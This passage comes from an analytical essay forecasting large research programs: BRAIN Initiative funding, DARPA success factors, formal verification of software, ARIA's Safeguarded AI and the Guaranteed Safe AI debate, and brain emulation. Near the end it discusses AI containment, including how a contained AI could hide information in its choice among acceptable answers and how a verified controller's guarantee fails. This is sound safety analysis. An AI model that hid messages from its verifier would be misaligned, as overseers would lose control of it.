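- combine all these methods to explain how the brain produces thought and behaviour

"BRAIN 2025: A Scientific Vision" proposed spending $4.5 billion between fiscal 2016 and 2025. It expressed the hope that the work would eventually help people with brain diseases, but didn't promise a cure for any of those diseases by a certain date.

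The initiative has delivered many of the tools. In 2023, scientists it funded published an atlas of more than 5,000 cell types in the mouse brain and a first draft of a human brain atlas with more than 3,000. It also helped pay for modified viruses that carry genes into chosen types of neuron, probes that record from thousands of places in the brain, and some of the work behind recent connectomes. Private funders such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute also supported several of these projects.

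The BRAIN Initiative has had little effect on disease so far. In one trial it supported, four people with Parkinson's disease used implants that adjusted their electrical stimulation in response to brain signals. They spent about half as much time with their most troublesome symptom as they did under constant stimulation. The result is promising, but the initiative has not yet measurably reduced deaths or disability from any brain disorder.

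The initiative's funding has been less steady than its progress on tools. The money comes from NIH's regular budget and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set its payments years in advance. The figures below come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026).

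| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

Over the three years after 2023, the initiative received $888 million less than it would have at the 2023 level. The Cures Act money ends after fiscal 2026, and according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, supporters want Congress to make up the difference. The cuts suggest that a program can meet its technical goals and still lose half its budget in two years. They are weak evidence about the quality of the science, because Congress scheduled the decline in Cures Act payments long before anyone could judge the results.

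### Promising tools instead of cures

Toolmakers can usually test a new probe in an animal within months and redesign it if it fails. A cure for a brain disease needs the tool and then several other things to go right:

P(cure) = P(tool works) × P(it reveals a treatable cause) × P(a treatment follows).

If the program's three successive steps had 80, 30 and 10 percent chances of success, it would have an 80 percent chance of delivering its tool and a 2.4 percent chance of delivering a cure. These chances are invented, but 10 percent is not especially harsh for the last step, since only about one drug program in fifteen gets from its first human trial to approval.

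Tool programs also score well because their goals are easier to meet partially. If a team aims to record from a million neurons and manages ten thousand, other scientists can still use the device. So if the BRAIN Initiative counts as a success, it is evidence about the odds of building tools. Likewise, when ARIA changed the goal of its Safeguarded AI program from a gatekeeper to a verification toolkit, the program became more likely to succeed, but the odds of getting a safe gatekeeper did not rise by as much.

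### The case for decades of basic research

Defenders of the War on Cancer reply that its critics judged it too early. Siegel and colleagues at the American Cancer Society attribute recent gains against advanced cancers to decades of basic research and clinical trials. The society lobbies for research funding, so it has an interest in this argument, but some of the history is easy to check. Scientists noticed an abnormal chromosome in chronic myeloid leukaemia in 1960 and worked out in the 1980s how it produced a faulty enzyme, and regulators approved a drug against that enzyme in 2001.

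Cancer research also helped against AIDS, a benefit nobody planning a cancer program in the 1960s could have predicted. Gallo ran a tumour laboratory at the NCI, and his team's AIDS research used methods it had developed while looking for viruses that cause human cancer. The chemist Jerome Horwitz first made AZT in 1964, with NCI money, as a cancer drug. It failed against cancer, but two decades later NCI scientists helped show that it worked against HIV.

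These examples are a good argument for funding basic research, though some of the discoveries came before the 1971 Act or would have happened without it. They give little reason to expect a specific result by a set date. The leukaemia drug came 41 years after the first clue, and most types of cancer still can't be cured once they have spread. Across these campaigns, funding produced knowledge fairly reliably, but the promised cure or vaccine came late, only in part, or not at all unless scientists already had something that worked.

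A forecaster can therefore give a well-funded emulation program a high chance of teaching neuroscientists something important but a low chance of producing a human upload by 2040.

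## Features of problems and organizations that go with success

The smallpox campaign and the search for an HIV vaccine both had public money and able scientists, so their different results probably came from differences between the problems. Features of a problem, and of the organization working on it, may help a forecaster decide whether to put a new program's odds above or below the base rate for its reference class, but they can't supply the base rate.

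### Features of the problem

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science and technology policy, published three rules in Nature for recognizing problems that technology can fix. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. As Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, notes, both subjects have had extensive research, but it has achieved far more in vaccination. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains the rules:

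1. The technology largely embodies the link from cause to effect. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Knowledge about reading helps only if schools train teachers to apply it.
2. People can judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, schools and insurers can then work towards the same end without first settling what counts as a benefit.
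3. Research improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccine makers have built on the same basic method for more than two centuries, and it came from trial and error and folk wisdom, not from basic research.

Sarewitz and Nelson think nobody should expect or advertise quick results on a problem that fails these rules. They think funders should describe the work as a search for fundamental knowledge, with a significant chance of failure.

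Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz call the rules a broad heuristic and suggest using them to screen technologies as one step in a longer selection process. The rules do seem insufficient on their own, because an HIV vaccine would have passed all three in 1984. It would have prevented infection directly, a trial could count infections, and researchers had two centuries of vaccines to build on. But researchers had no proof that an HIV vaccine was possible, because almost nobody clears the virus.

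Proof of possibility is therefore a fourth feature. *The Science of Moonshots*, from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly says that a moonshot needs a clear method as well as a clear goal. Its example of a failure is Europe's Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without simulating a human brain. Critics had said from the start that the technology was nowhere near ready. But critics also said this about the Human Genome Project, and the federation agrees that the genome project lacked adequate technology at its launch. Its planners at least knew how much cheaper sequencing had to become, whereas nobody knows how much detail a simulated brain needs.

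A fifth feature is fast feedback. A team that can test an idea in six weeks can try about 170 ideas in twenty years, while a team that needs five years per test can try four. If each idea has an independent 2 percent chance of working, the first team has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and the second has an 8 percent chance. But a funder who insisted on fast feedback would have to turn down a lot of important work. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that many important problems are hard because nobody has a credible early measure of whether a solution will work.

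The sixth feature is divisibility into units, such as the bases of a genome, where enough units would complete the job.

### Features of the organization

Nextgov lists the four factors that helped technologies reach users in GAO's sample of ten DARPA programs:

- military or commercial demand
- a link to a research area in which DARPA already had a sustained interest
- collaboration with the organizations that might adopt the technology
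- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO rated demand and sustained interest as the most important factors, and found that both were generally evident when a program began. The other two factors appeared only once work was under way. One of them, achieving technical goals, is itself a measure of success, so it can't be used to forecast success at the start.

Even an agency's sustained interest in a problem is hard to interpret. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta 2019) reports that some new DARPA programs resemble earlier ones that failed, and that the agency tries again when technology has advanced. A forecaster who leaves out the earlier failures will overstate the odds of success.

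*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) describes an "ARPA model" that other agencies have copied. Its main elements are a flexible organization and program directors with wide authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits practical missions that depend on young technologies, whose performance could still rise steeply. Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule, by contrast, favours older technologies with an established core. Both views can be right if ARPA-style programs fail more often but achieve more when they work.

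DARPA itself often departs from the model. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine programs and found no single way of creating them. The manager of one large AI program, which led to Apple's Siri, arrived after the research teams had submitted their proposals. Several interviewees considered their own program atypical. The nine cases also lean towards programs that DARPA publicized, so they can't show how often its methods work. A forecaster therefore learns very little from a new agency's claim to follow DARPA, such as ARIA's.

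The stealth aircraft is one of DARPA's best-known successes. In the mid-1970s George Heilmeier, the agency's director, refused to build a prototype without Air Force backing, but the Air Force saw little value in a strike aircraft that radar could barely detect. The Air Force agreed after the Defense Department promised not to take the money from existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. DARPA had paid several companies for competing studies. Lockheed, which built the prototype, was not one of them. It had to ask to join, and it took part without pay.

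*DARPA—The Innovation Icon* (Windham and Van Atta, 2019) describes two failures at DARPA. Project AGILE supported American forces in Vietnam and elsewhere for about a decade. William Godel ran it with so much freedom that DARPA's directors knew little about what it was doing, and one of them later called it "an abysmal failure, a glorious failure". A leader's authority can therefore protect bad work as well as good. The Future Combat System, a plan for using robots in ground warfare, had the Army as a partner from the beginning. The Army rushed it into procurement, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled it after the government had spent about $20 billion. It failed despite having an eager user, whereas another program succeeded with a reluctant one.

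A strong leader may matter less when the goal is clear and many institutions share the work. The Human Genome Project's first director resigned in 1992, and nearly a year passed before a successor took over, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the project kept making progress.

### Six programs scored

In the table below, 1 means a program clearly had a feature, ½ means it partly did, and 0 means it did not. The problem scores describe the state of each problem when the main commitment began: 1942 for the bomb, 1961 for Apollo, 1990 for the genome, 1971 for cancer and 1982 for the Fifth Generation project. For fusion, they describe 1976, the year of the American plan. The organizational scores cover each program's whole life.

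| Feature | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Genome project | Fusion | War on Cancer | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from cause to effect | 1: chain reaction releases energy | 1: rocket carries the crew | 1: sequencing reads bases | 1: fusion heat drives turbines | 0: causes mostly unknown | 0: fast inference isn't understanding |
| Clear criteria | 1: an explosion | 1: a landing and return | 1: bases and error rate | 1: electricity sold | ½: experts disputed the measure | ½: speed was measurable, understanding wasn't |
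| Existing technical core | ½: laboratory methods only | 1: rockets that reached orbit | 1: Sanger sequencing | ½: tokamaks far below break-even | ½: drugs for a few cancers | ½: logic programming |
| Proof of possibility | ½: a reactor but no explosion | 1: probes had hit the Moon | 1: a virus's whole genome | ½: stars and hydrogen bombs | ½: a few cures | ½: brains but no machines |
| Fast feedback | 1: laboratory tests | 1: frequent test flights | 1: yearly costs and output | ½: slow on large machines | 0: survival takes years to measure | ½: quick for speed only |
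| Divisible into units | ½: factories but not the design | ½: separate parts, all essential | 1: bases | 0: each big step needs a new machine | ½: one cancer at a time | 0: inferences don't add up to understanding |
| **Problem total (of 6)** | **4½** | **5½** | **6** | **3½** | **2** | **2** |
| Parallel approaches | 1: five ways to make material | 0: one route from 1962 | 1: old and new methods | 1: tokamaks, mirrors and lasers | 1: many drugs and laboratories | 0: one theory of intelligence |
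| Empowered leader | 1: Groves | 1: NASA's managers | ½: two agencies shared control | 0: many national programs | ½: NCI led independent scientists | 1: one research director |
| Stable money | 1: wartime priority | 1: lasted until the landing | 1: close to plan overall | ½: American cuts, steadier ITER | 1: decades of support | 1: ran its full ten years |
| Waiting user | 1: the military | 1: the White House | 1: biologists | ½: utilities, at the right price | 1: doctors and patients | ½: firms soon preferred ordinary computers |
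| **Organization total (of 4)** | **4** | **3** | **3½** | **2** | **3½** | **2½** |

The three successes have the three highest problem totals. The organization totals are much less useful, because the War on Cancer scores the same as the genome project and higher than Apollo. Fast feedback is the only feature on which every success outscores every other program.

### How far to trust the scores

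This pattern is weak evidence. There are 20 ways to choose three programs out of six, so meaningless scores would put the three successes on top one time in 20. With ten features and six cases, an analyst could also get almost any ranking by choosing which features to count.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone who shared the Fifth Generation planners' faith in fast inference would have given the project 1 for cause and effect and 1 for divisibility, raising its problem total from 2 to 4. A scorer in 1976, when small fusion machines were still improving quickly, might reasonably have given fusion 1 for feedback and ½ for divisibility, for a total of 4½, the same as the Manhattan Project's.

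The War on Cancer's low score is better supported, because Spiegelman and others made the same objection at the time. A forecaster should look for critics like these, though they can be wrong, as the genome project's critics were.

Some of the organizational features may also result from success. Congress finds it easier to keep paying for a program that is going well, and more users want a technology once it works. Historians write more about the leaders of famous programs than about leaders like Godel, whom few people have heard of, so Groves looks like evidence for strong leadership.

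A fairer test would use a whole cohort, including both successes and failures. Richardson found early warning signs, such as the lack of a clear objective, in three of DARPA's failures from 1991, but a forecaster also needs to know how many of the successes had them. At least one success, the SPEAKeasy radio, had no sponsor ready. People who didn't know the outcomes could score all 18 programs from their founding documents. Even then, 18 cases would be enough to test only one or two features.

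### What a forecaster can use at the start

A forecaster can check four of the problem features before work begins: clear criteria, an existing core, proof of possibility and divisibility. The speed of feedback is fairly easy to estimate from early experiments. The link from cause to effect is harder to judge because a program's supporters believe they have one, so someone outside the program should score it.

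The organizational features are only partly visible in advance. A budget shows how many approaches a program will fund at first, and a charter shows what authority the leader has but not how well the leader will use it. Evaluators can see how much money a funder has committed, but not whether funding will remain stable. They should give credit for demand if a user has offered money or staff, but little credit for a letter of support. They should assess GAO's last two factors, collaboration and achieved goals, only once there is something to observe.

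Heilmeier left DARPA a list of questions for anyone proposing a program, which Cheney and Van Atta reprint. They include what the proposer is trying to do, stated without jargon, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. The checklist below is in the same spirit. A supporter and a critic should each answer it independently, score each question 0, ½ or 1 with a written reason, and date the answers. They should not change the scores afterward, and should record later evidence separately.

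1. If the technology met its specification, would it solve the problem without many people having to change how they work?
2. Could a judge who dislikes the program still tell whether it had succeeded?
3. Does a working version exist, and by what factor does it have to improve?
4. Has anyone, or anything in nature, already achieved the result, at least on a small scale?
5. How long does it take to find out that an idea has failed, and how many attempts fit in before the deadline?
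6. What is the unit of progress, and would enough units finish the job?
7. How many independent approaches does the budget cover, and who has the authority to stop the ones that fail?
8. How many years of money has a funder already committed, and has any user contributed money or staff?

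## What formal verification projects say about provable AI safety

Formal verification projects are closer precedents for provable AI safety than the Moon landing or the War on Cancer. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to verify real software by producing machine-checked proofs that it satisfies a precise specification. They have finished several difficult projects and abandoned others, and sceptics have tested some of the finished ones for mistakes. This record is good evidence for provable safety only where an AI's effects on the world can be specified and modelled about as well as software can.

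### How a machine-checked proof works

Suppose a program has to find the midpoint of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is no larger than *b*. The program is a single line:

*m* = (*a* + *b*) / 2, rounded down.

The specification is *a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*. The sum *a* + *b* is at least 2*a* and at most 2*b*, so half of it lies between *a* and *b*. Rounding down can't take it below *a*, because *a* is a whole number. An engineer would write these steps for a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean that checks each step against a few rules of logic. Nobody then has to trust the engineer's reasoning, and the proof covers every pair of numbers, while testing can cover only some.

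The program can still go wrong. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allow a maximum of about 2.1 billion. If *a* is 1.5 billion and *b* is 2 billion, the sum is too large to store and wraps round to a negative number, giving a midpoint of about −397 million. The proof doesn't rule out this error because it assumes that whole numbers can be any size. The software engineer Joshua Bloch wrote in 2006 that this mistake had gone unnoticed in Java's standard library for about nine years.

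The specification is also too weak, because a program that always returned *a* would satisfy it. A proof assistant can't catch either error, since the engineer chooses the specification and the model of the computer before the proof begins.

### The main successes

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the proof in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the verified part at 7,500 lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

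Klein (2009) explains that the C code does only what the specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore can't crash or get stuck in an infinite loop, and no malicious input can subvert it. The team assumed that the hardware, the compiler and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) extended the proof to the compiled program and to broader security properties.

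The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and research. If a person works 1,760 hours a year, the specific part cost

11 × 1,760 / 7,500 ≈ 2.6 hours per line of C.

Including work on the tools, verifying the seL4 kernel took 4.7 hours a line. Klein expected that a similar team could verify another kernel in 6 person-years, or 1.4 hours a line. At that rate a million lines would take 800 person-years, and probably more, because changes in one place can affect proofs everywhere else. One new feature changed less than 5 percent of seL4's code but required about a year of extra proof work, 17 percent of the original effort. AI developers change their systems far more drastically, since retraining a neural network can alter every number in it.

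Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification effort began, and the proof uncovered another 144. Heiser (2009) counts around 150 more in the design and another 150 in the specification. A proof attempt can expose an error in the specification that conflicts with the design, but not a misunderstanding present in both.

CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy, translates C into instructions for a processor. Its proof guarantees that the translated program behaves as the original should, provided the original avoids operations that C leaves undefined. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says the work took six years. It also says the seL4 operating system kernel took twenty years, but that figure was in person-years, so the CompCert figure may be in person-years too.

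Verified code has reached the most users through cryptography. Firefox began using routines from a verified library called HACL* in 2017, and Chrome uses routines from another project, Fiat-Crypto. These routines are unusually well suited to formal proof because they are short, rarely change and have exact mathematical definitions.

DARPA's HACMS program put verified software into vehicles. In one test, attackers started with control of the camera software on an unmanned helicopter and had six weeks to break into the rest of its computers, but failed. The engineers had verified only seL4 and other critical components, and the proofs covered security but didn't address whether the helicopter would fly safely in a storm.

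### Bugs that the proofs missed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system or network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca's team found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

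Xuejun Yang and colleagues got a similar result in 2011, when they tested 11 compilers with randomly generated C programs and found more than 325 unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert were outside its verified part. The latest version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested that they could not get to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

Proofs can also cover the wrong property. Researchers had proved important properties of the procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could decrypt some traffic by tricking a device into reinstalling an old key. The proofs were valid, but they didn't cover when a device installs the key.

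These studies are encouraging for verified software because engineers can focus their testing on the small part that the proof leaves out. For an AI system acting in the world, the proof could leave out most of what matters for safety.

### Two grand challenges

Klein's survey of earlier work shows that famous projects such as seL4 give too favourable an impression of verification. In the late 1970s, a project at UCLA to verify a secure version of Unix finished 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its proofs. Simplifying the kernel enough to verify it made it about ten times slower. Another project of the period, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proof of its code. The first completed kernel proof covered an idealized kernel of 320 lines. Researchers needed about thirty years to get from the first serious attempts to seL4.

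Two proposals had much broader goals. In 1994 an anonymous group published the QED manifesto, which called for a computer library of all important mathematical knowledge, with a machine-checked proof of every result. The group held two workshops, but the project faded because few mathematicians wanted to do the work and formal proofs looked little like the mathematics they knew. In 2017 other people started Mathlib, a library for the proof assistant Lean. Mathlib now covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and some research topics. QED failed on any twenty-year test, but people later wanted what it described and built part of it.

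In 2003 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a "verifying compiler", which would automatically check that the programs it compiled were correct. He and his colleagues later planned a fifteen-year international effort around verified software. That effort helped improve verification tools, which companies now use on selected components. But ordinary compilers still can't prove that ordinary programs work, and most programs don't have a specification to check them against.

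So researchers have repeatedly verified single programs they chose for the purpose, but have missed the goal of verifying programs across a whole field. A gatekeeper for any powerful AI resembles the grand challenges, because nobody can choose in advance which situations the gatekeeper will have to handle.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has begun to remove one of the main obstacles to those broader goals. In 2026, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify cryptographic code from the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote a formal model of the processor and then drafted specifications, which took about 1.2 million lines of Lean. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matched the specifications. The project took four weeks, according to *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* in The Indian Express.

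Together, the two sets of proofs are more than thirty times as long as seL4's. Length exaggerates the achievement, since a proof about individual processor instructions is likely to be repetitive, but four weeks is still remarkably fast. The system also rejected older versions of Signal with known flaws, which is some evidence that it wasn't approving everything. The project covered only parts of the protocol, and Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could work for all software.

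People still had to review the parts that no proof could check. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents flagged 1 percent of the codebase for human review. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that 1 percent was about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read carefully in a month.

### Proofs about neural networks

The Signal proof concerned code that AI checked, not the AI's own behaviour. Proofs about neural networks are much less advanced. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, too many to check one at a time.

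Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating limits on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y* and outputs zero if the result is negative. If *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 2. This range includes every possible output, but it may be wider than necessary. If *x* always equals *y*, for example, the true maximum is 1. The excess can grow from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to be useful.

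Newer tools solve many of the aircraft problems in seconds and can handle some networks with millions of parameters. They mostly prove narrow claims, such as that no tiny change to an image's pixels will change the label the network gives it. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger, and their safety is also harder to specify. An engineer can precisely specify a tiny change to a pixel, but nobody knows how to specify deception as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

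### The change of direction at ARIA

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program was meant to extend verification to physical systems. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the program funded nine teams in April 2025 for preparatory work. One Oxford team, SAGEflex, is working on AI that would coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. The team says grid operators have avoided this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

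ARIA has since cancelled the next phase, which would have funded teams to build such applications. The nine projects are continuing to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. Ammann became director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now the agency's chief executive. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of using powerful AI than an open chat service. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, but it now considers that assumption false.

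The current plan closely resembles HACMS, except that AI would do much of the proof work. Ammann is accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. ARIA closed its first call for these projects in July 2026 and has not yet announced the winners.

The cancelled phase would have been the best test of whether engineers can write trustworthy models of physical systems, so even complete success in cybersecurity will add little evidence on that question. The program also depends partly on the problem it hopes to reduce, because AI help with verification is more useful when the models are reliable and aligned. Ammann therefore lists whether leading AI models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030" among the program's open questions.

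### The dispute over world models and specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the combination of world model, safety specification and verifier that ARIA adopted. The table compares the proposal's requirements with what engineers have already verified.

| | seL4 | Signal's cryptography | AI controller for a power grid | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
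| Specification | What each kernel operation does | The mathematical definition of the encryption | Limits on voltage, frequency and blackouts | Every serious kind of harm |
| Model | A processor | A processor and Linux | Power lines, generators, weather and demand | People, institutions, biology and other AI systems |
| Scale | 7,500 lines of C | Parts of one protocol | A neural network with a simpler backup | A very large network that can use other software |
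| Progress by 2026 | Finished | Finished | Research projects | No complete method |

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, thinks advocates have underestimated the last two columns. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a faulty transistor could still have caused a crash. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to apply at best to rough models of the world, over short periods. Ammann quotes many of his objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and answers them one by one.

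Ammann agrees that every guarantee is relative to a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true. A model that gives a machine's temperature only as "below 50 degrees" may be enough to prove that the machine won't catch fire. For the same reason, engineers wouldn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson also says they would lack. Monitors could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer mode if the two don't match.

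The reply is right in principle, but a sound model can be useless. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz. A model that puts the frequency between 0 and 1,000 hertz is sound but doesn't help an engineer. A range of 49.9 to 50.1 hertz would be much more useful, but the frequency would sometimes fall outside it. The disagreement is mainly about how often anyone can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to use. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that this is feasible "risible" and added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second objection is weaker, because monitors are meant to catch errors in the model, which no proof can rule out.

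The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine won't make something dangerous, since that would mean predicting a virus's effects on a whole human body. Ammann suggests testing only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, because a virus that can't enter a cell can't infect it. This test would also block some useful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's test is much less demanding than simulating a whole body, but biologists would still have to predict every dangerous protein interaction, and the test doesn't cover toxins.

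Dickson also says most advocates want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 proposal allows a limit on the probability of harm instead. The correction is fair, though other advocates have promised more. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI.

AI may not help with models and specifications as much as it helps with proofs. Dickson doubts that it will do so in time. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while people check the result. The Signal project slightly supports Ammann's view, because the agents drafted the processor model and the specifications as well as the proofs. But there is no equivalent of a processor's detailed manual for how a population will respond to a persuasive AI.

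Even a valid proof might not apply to the machine in use because, as Dickson points out, buyers can't easily confirm that a machine's circuits match the design in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Engineers already use both for other purposes, so this objection looks easier to answer than the ones about modelling.

### A narrow guarantee

The best case for provable safety is a controller in a field that engineers already model well, such as part of a power grid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that avoids having to prove much about the neural network:

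1. Engineers build a simple backup controller and prove that it can bring the system back to safety from a known range of conditions.
2. The neural network proposes each action.
3. A checker uses the model to predict where the system will be about two steps later.
4. If the backup could still recover from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The network can be as large and opaque as its designers like, because the guarantee depends only on the backup, the checker and the model. The checker also has to predict only a short way ahead, so Dickson's point about short periods matters much less here. But the guarantee fails if the model omits something important, such as a cyberattack that feeds the checker false readings, or a fault that disables the backup along with the rest of the system.

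For this kind of controller, the successes in verification are relevant evidence. Engineers have written similarly precise specifications before, AI is making the proofs much easier to produce, and there are plausible customers. The main technical risk is the model of the physical system. A forecaster should expect a demonstration somewhere, though not necessarily from ARIA, and should allow for a long delay before a grid operator relies on it. A verified firewall should come sooner because it mostly requires modeling computers.

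### A guarantee for general AI

Nobody has verified anything resembling a general AI agent's effects on society, and Ammann doesn't claim the approach can do this. She says in her reply that it suits fields where the science is solid and behaviour isn't chaotic, and that it isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She also excludes AI capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. For the most dangerous systems short of that level, the approach offers containment, in which people use the AI's answers only after a verifier has checked them.

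Containment has to stop the AI from hiding harmful information in its answers. If a proof shows that a problem has only one correct solution, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. But most useful problems have many acceptable solutions. Choosing one of 1,024 lets the AI send ten bits, and a thousand such answers let it send 10,000, enough for a short message. Engineers could limit the choices further, but the answers would then be somewhat less useful. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work would fit within these limits, and how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology.

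Competition makes the limits harder to keep. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but thinks restricting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive. If he is right, a company whose gatekeeper works could still lose customers to a rival that doesn't use one.

The record of seL4, CompCert and Signal should raise the estimate for a general guarantee only slightly, because those projects started with a specification that engineers could write and a machine whose rules they knew. Faster proofs don't supply either for human society. QED and the verifying compiler missed their goals even though mathematics and software are far easier to formalize than society is. A forecaster should give the general guarantee a much lower probability than the narrow one, and should raise the general estimate if somebody produces a sound and useful model of a system in which individual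 people's choices matter.

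## What brain mapping and simulation say about whole-brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its structure, record its activity, and build a model that behaves like the original for the same reasons. They have become very good at mapping small brains and are getting better at recording activity. Nobody has yet built such a model of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

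The table shows how far each task has got, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Map | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 300 | Complete since 1986 | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Separate circuits, such as eye control |
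| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete since 2024 | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming and simple navigation |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Tiny samples from patients | Tests of computer capacity |

Mapping is easier to speed up than recording. A preserved brain doesn't change, so a laboratory can spend years slicing and imaging it, or buy more microscopes to finish sooner. Recording has to happen while the animal is alive, and methods that cover many neurons are usually too slow to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording whole mammal brains neuron by neuron will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do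 reliably.

### Programs that promised a human brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005. In a 2009 TED talk, he said his team could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many. The team used an algorithm to infer the connections between the modeled neurons from the shapes of sampled neurons and general rules about how neurons connect, instead of mapping them. By the time Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, it had modeled larger parts of rodent brains but not a human brain.

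Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose for flagship funding in 2013. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred more signed later. They complained that the project was too narrow and poorly governed, and threatened to boycott it. A mediation committee largely agreed with them the following year. The project replaced its leadership and shifted towards shared databases and software.

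When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, its supporters pointed to a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing platform called EBRAINS, and personalized brain models that doctors were testing to guide epilepsy surgery. Critics thought the results were useful but too scattered to explain how the brain works. The project had reached many of its revised goals but had not simulated a human brain. It had spent about €600 million, much less than the €1 billion often quoted from the original plan.

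A shortage of computing power can't explain these failures. Researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using simplified neurons. None of these simulations could have used a real person's wiring, because there is no human connectome. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms.

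### Forty years with a map of the worm

The nematode C. elegans is a fairer test of simulation because modellers have had a map of its nervous system since 1986. Researchers planned comprehensive simulations in the late 1990s but never built them. A 2005 project, Virtual C. elegans, simulated the worm's movement but used machine learning to fill in values that nobody had measured.

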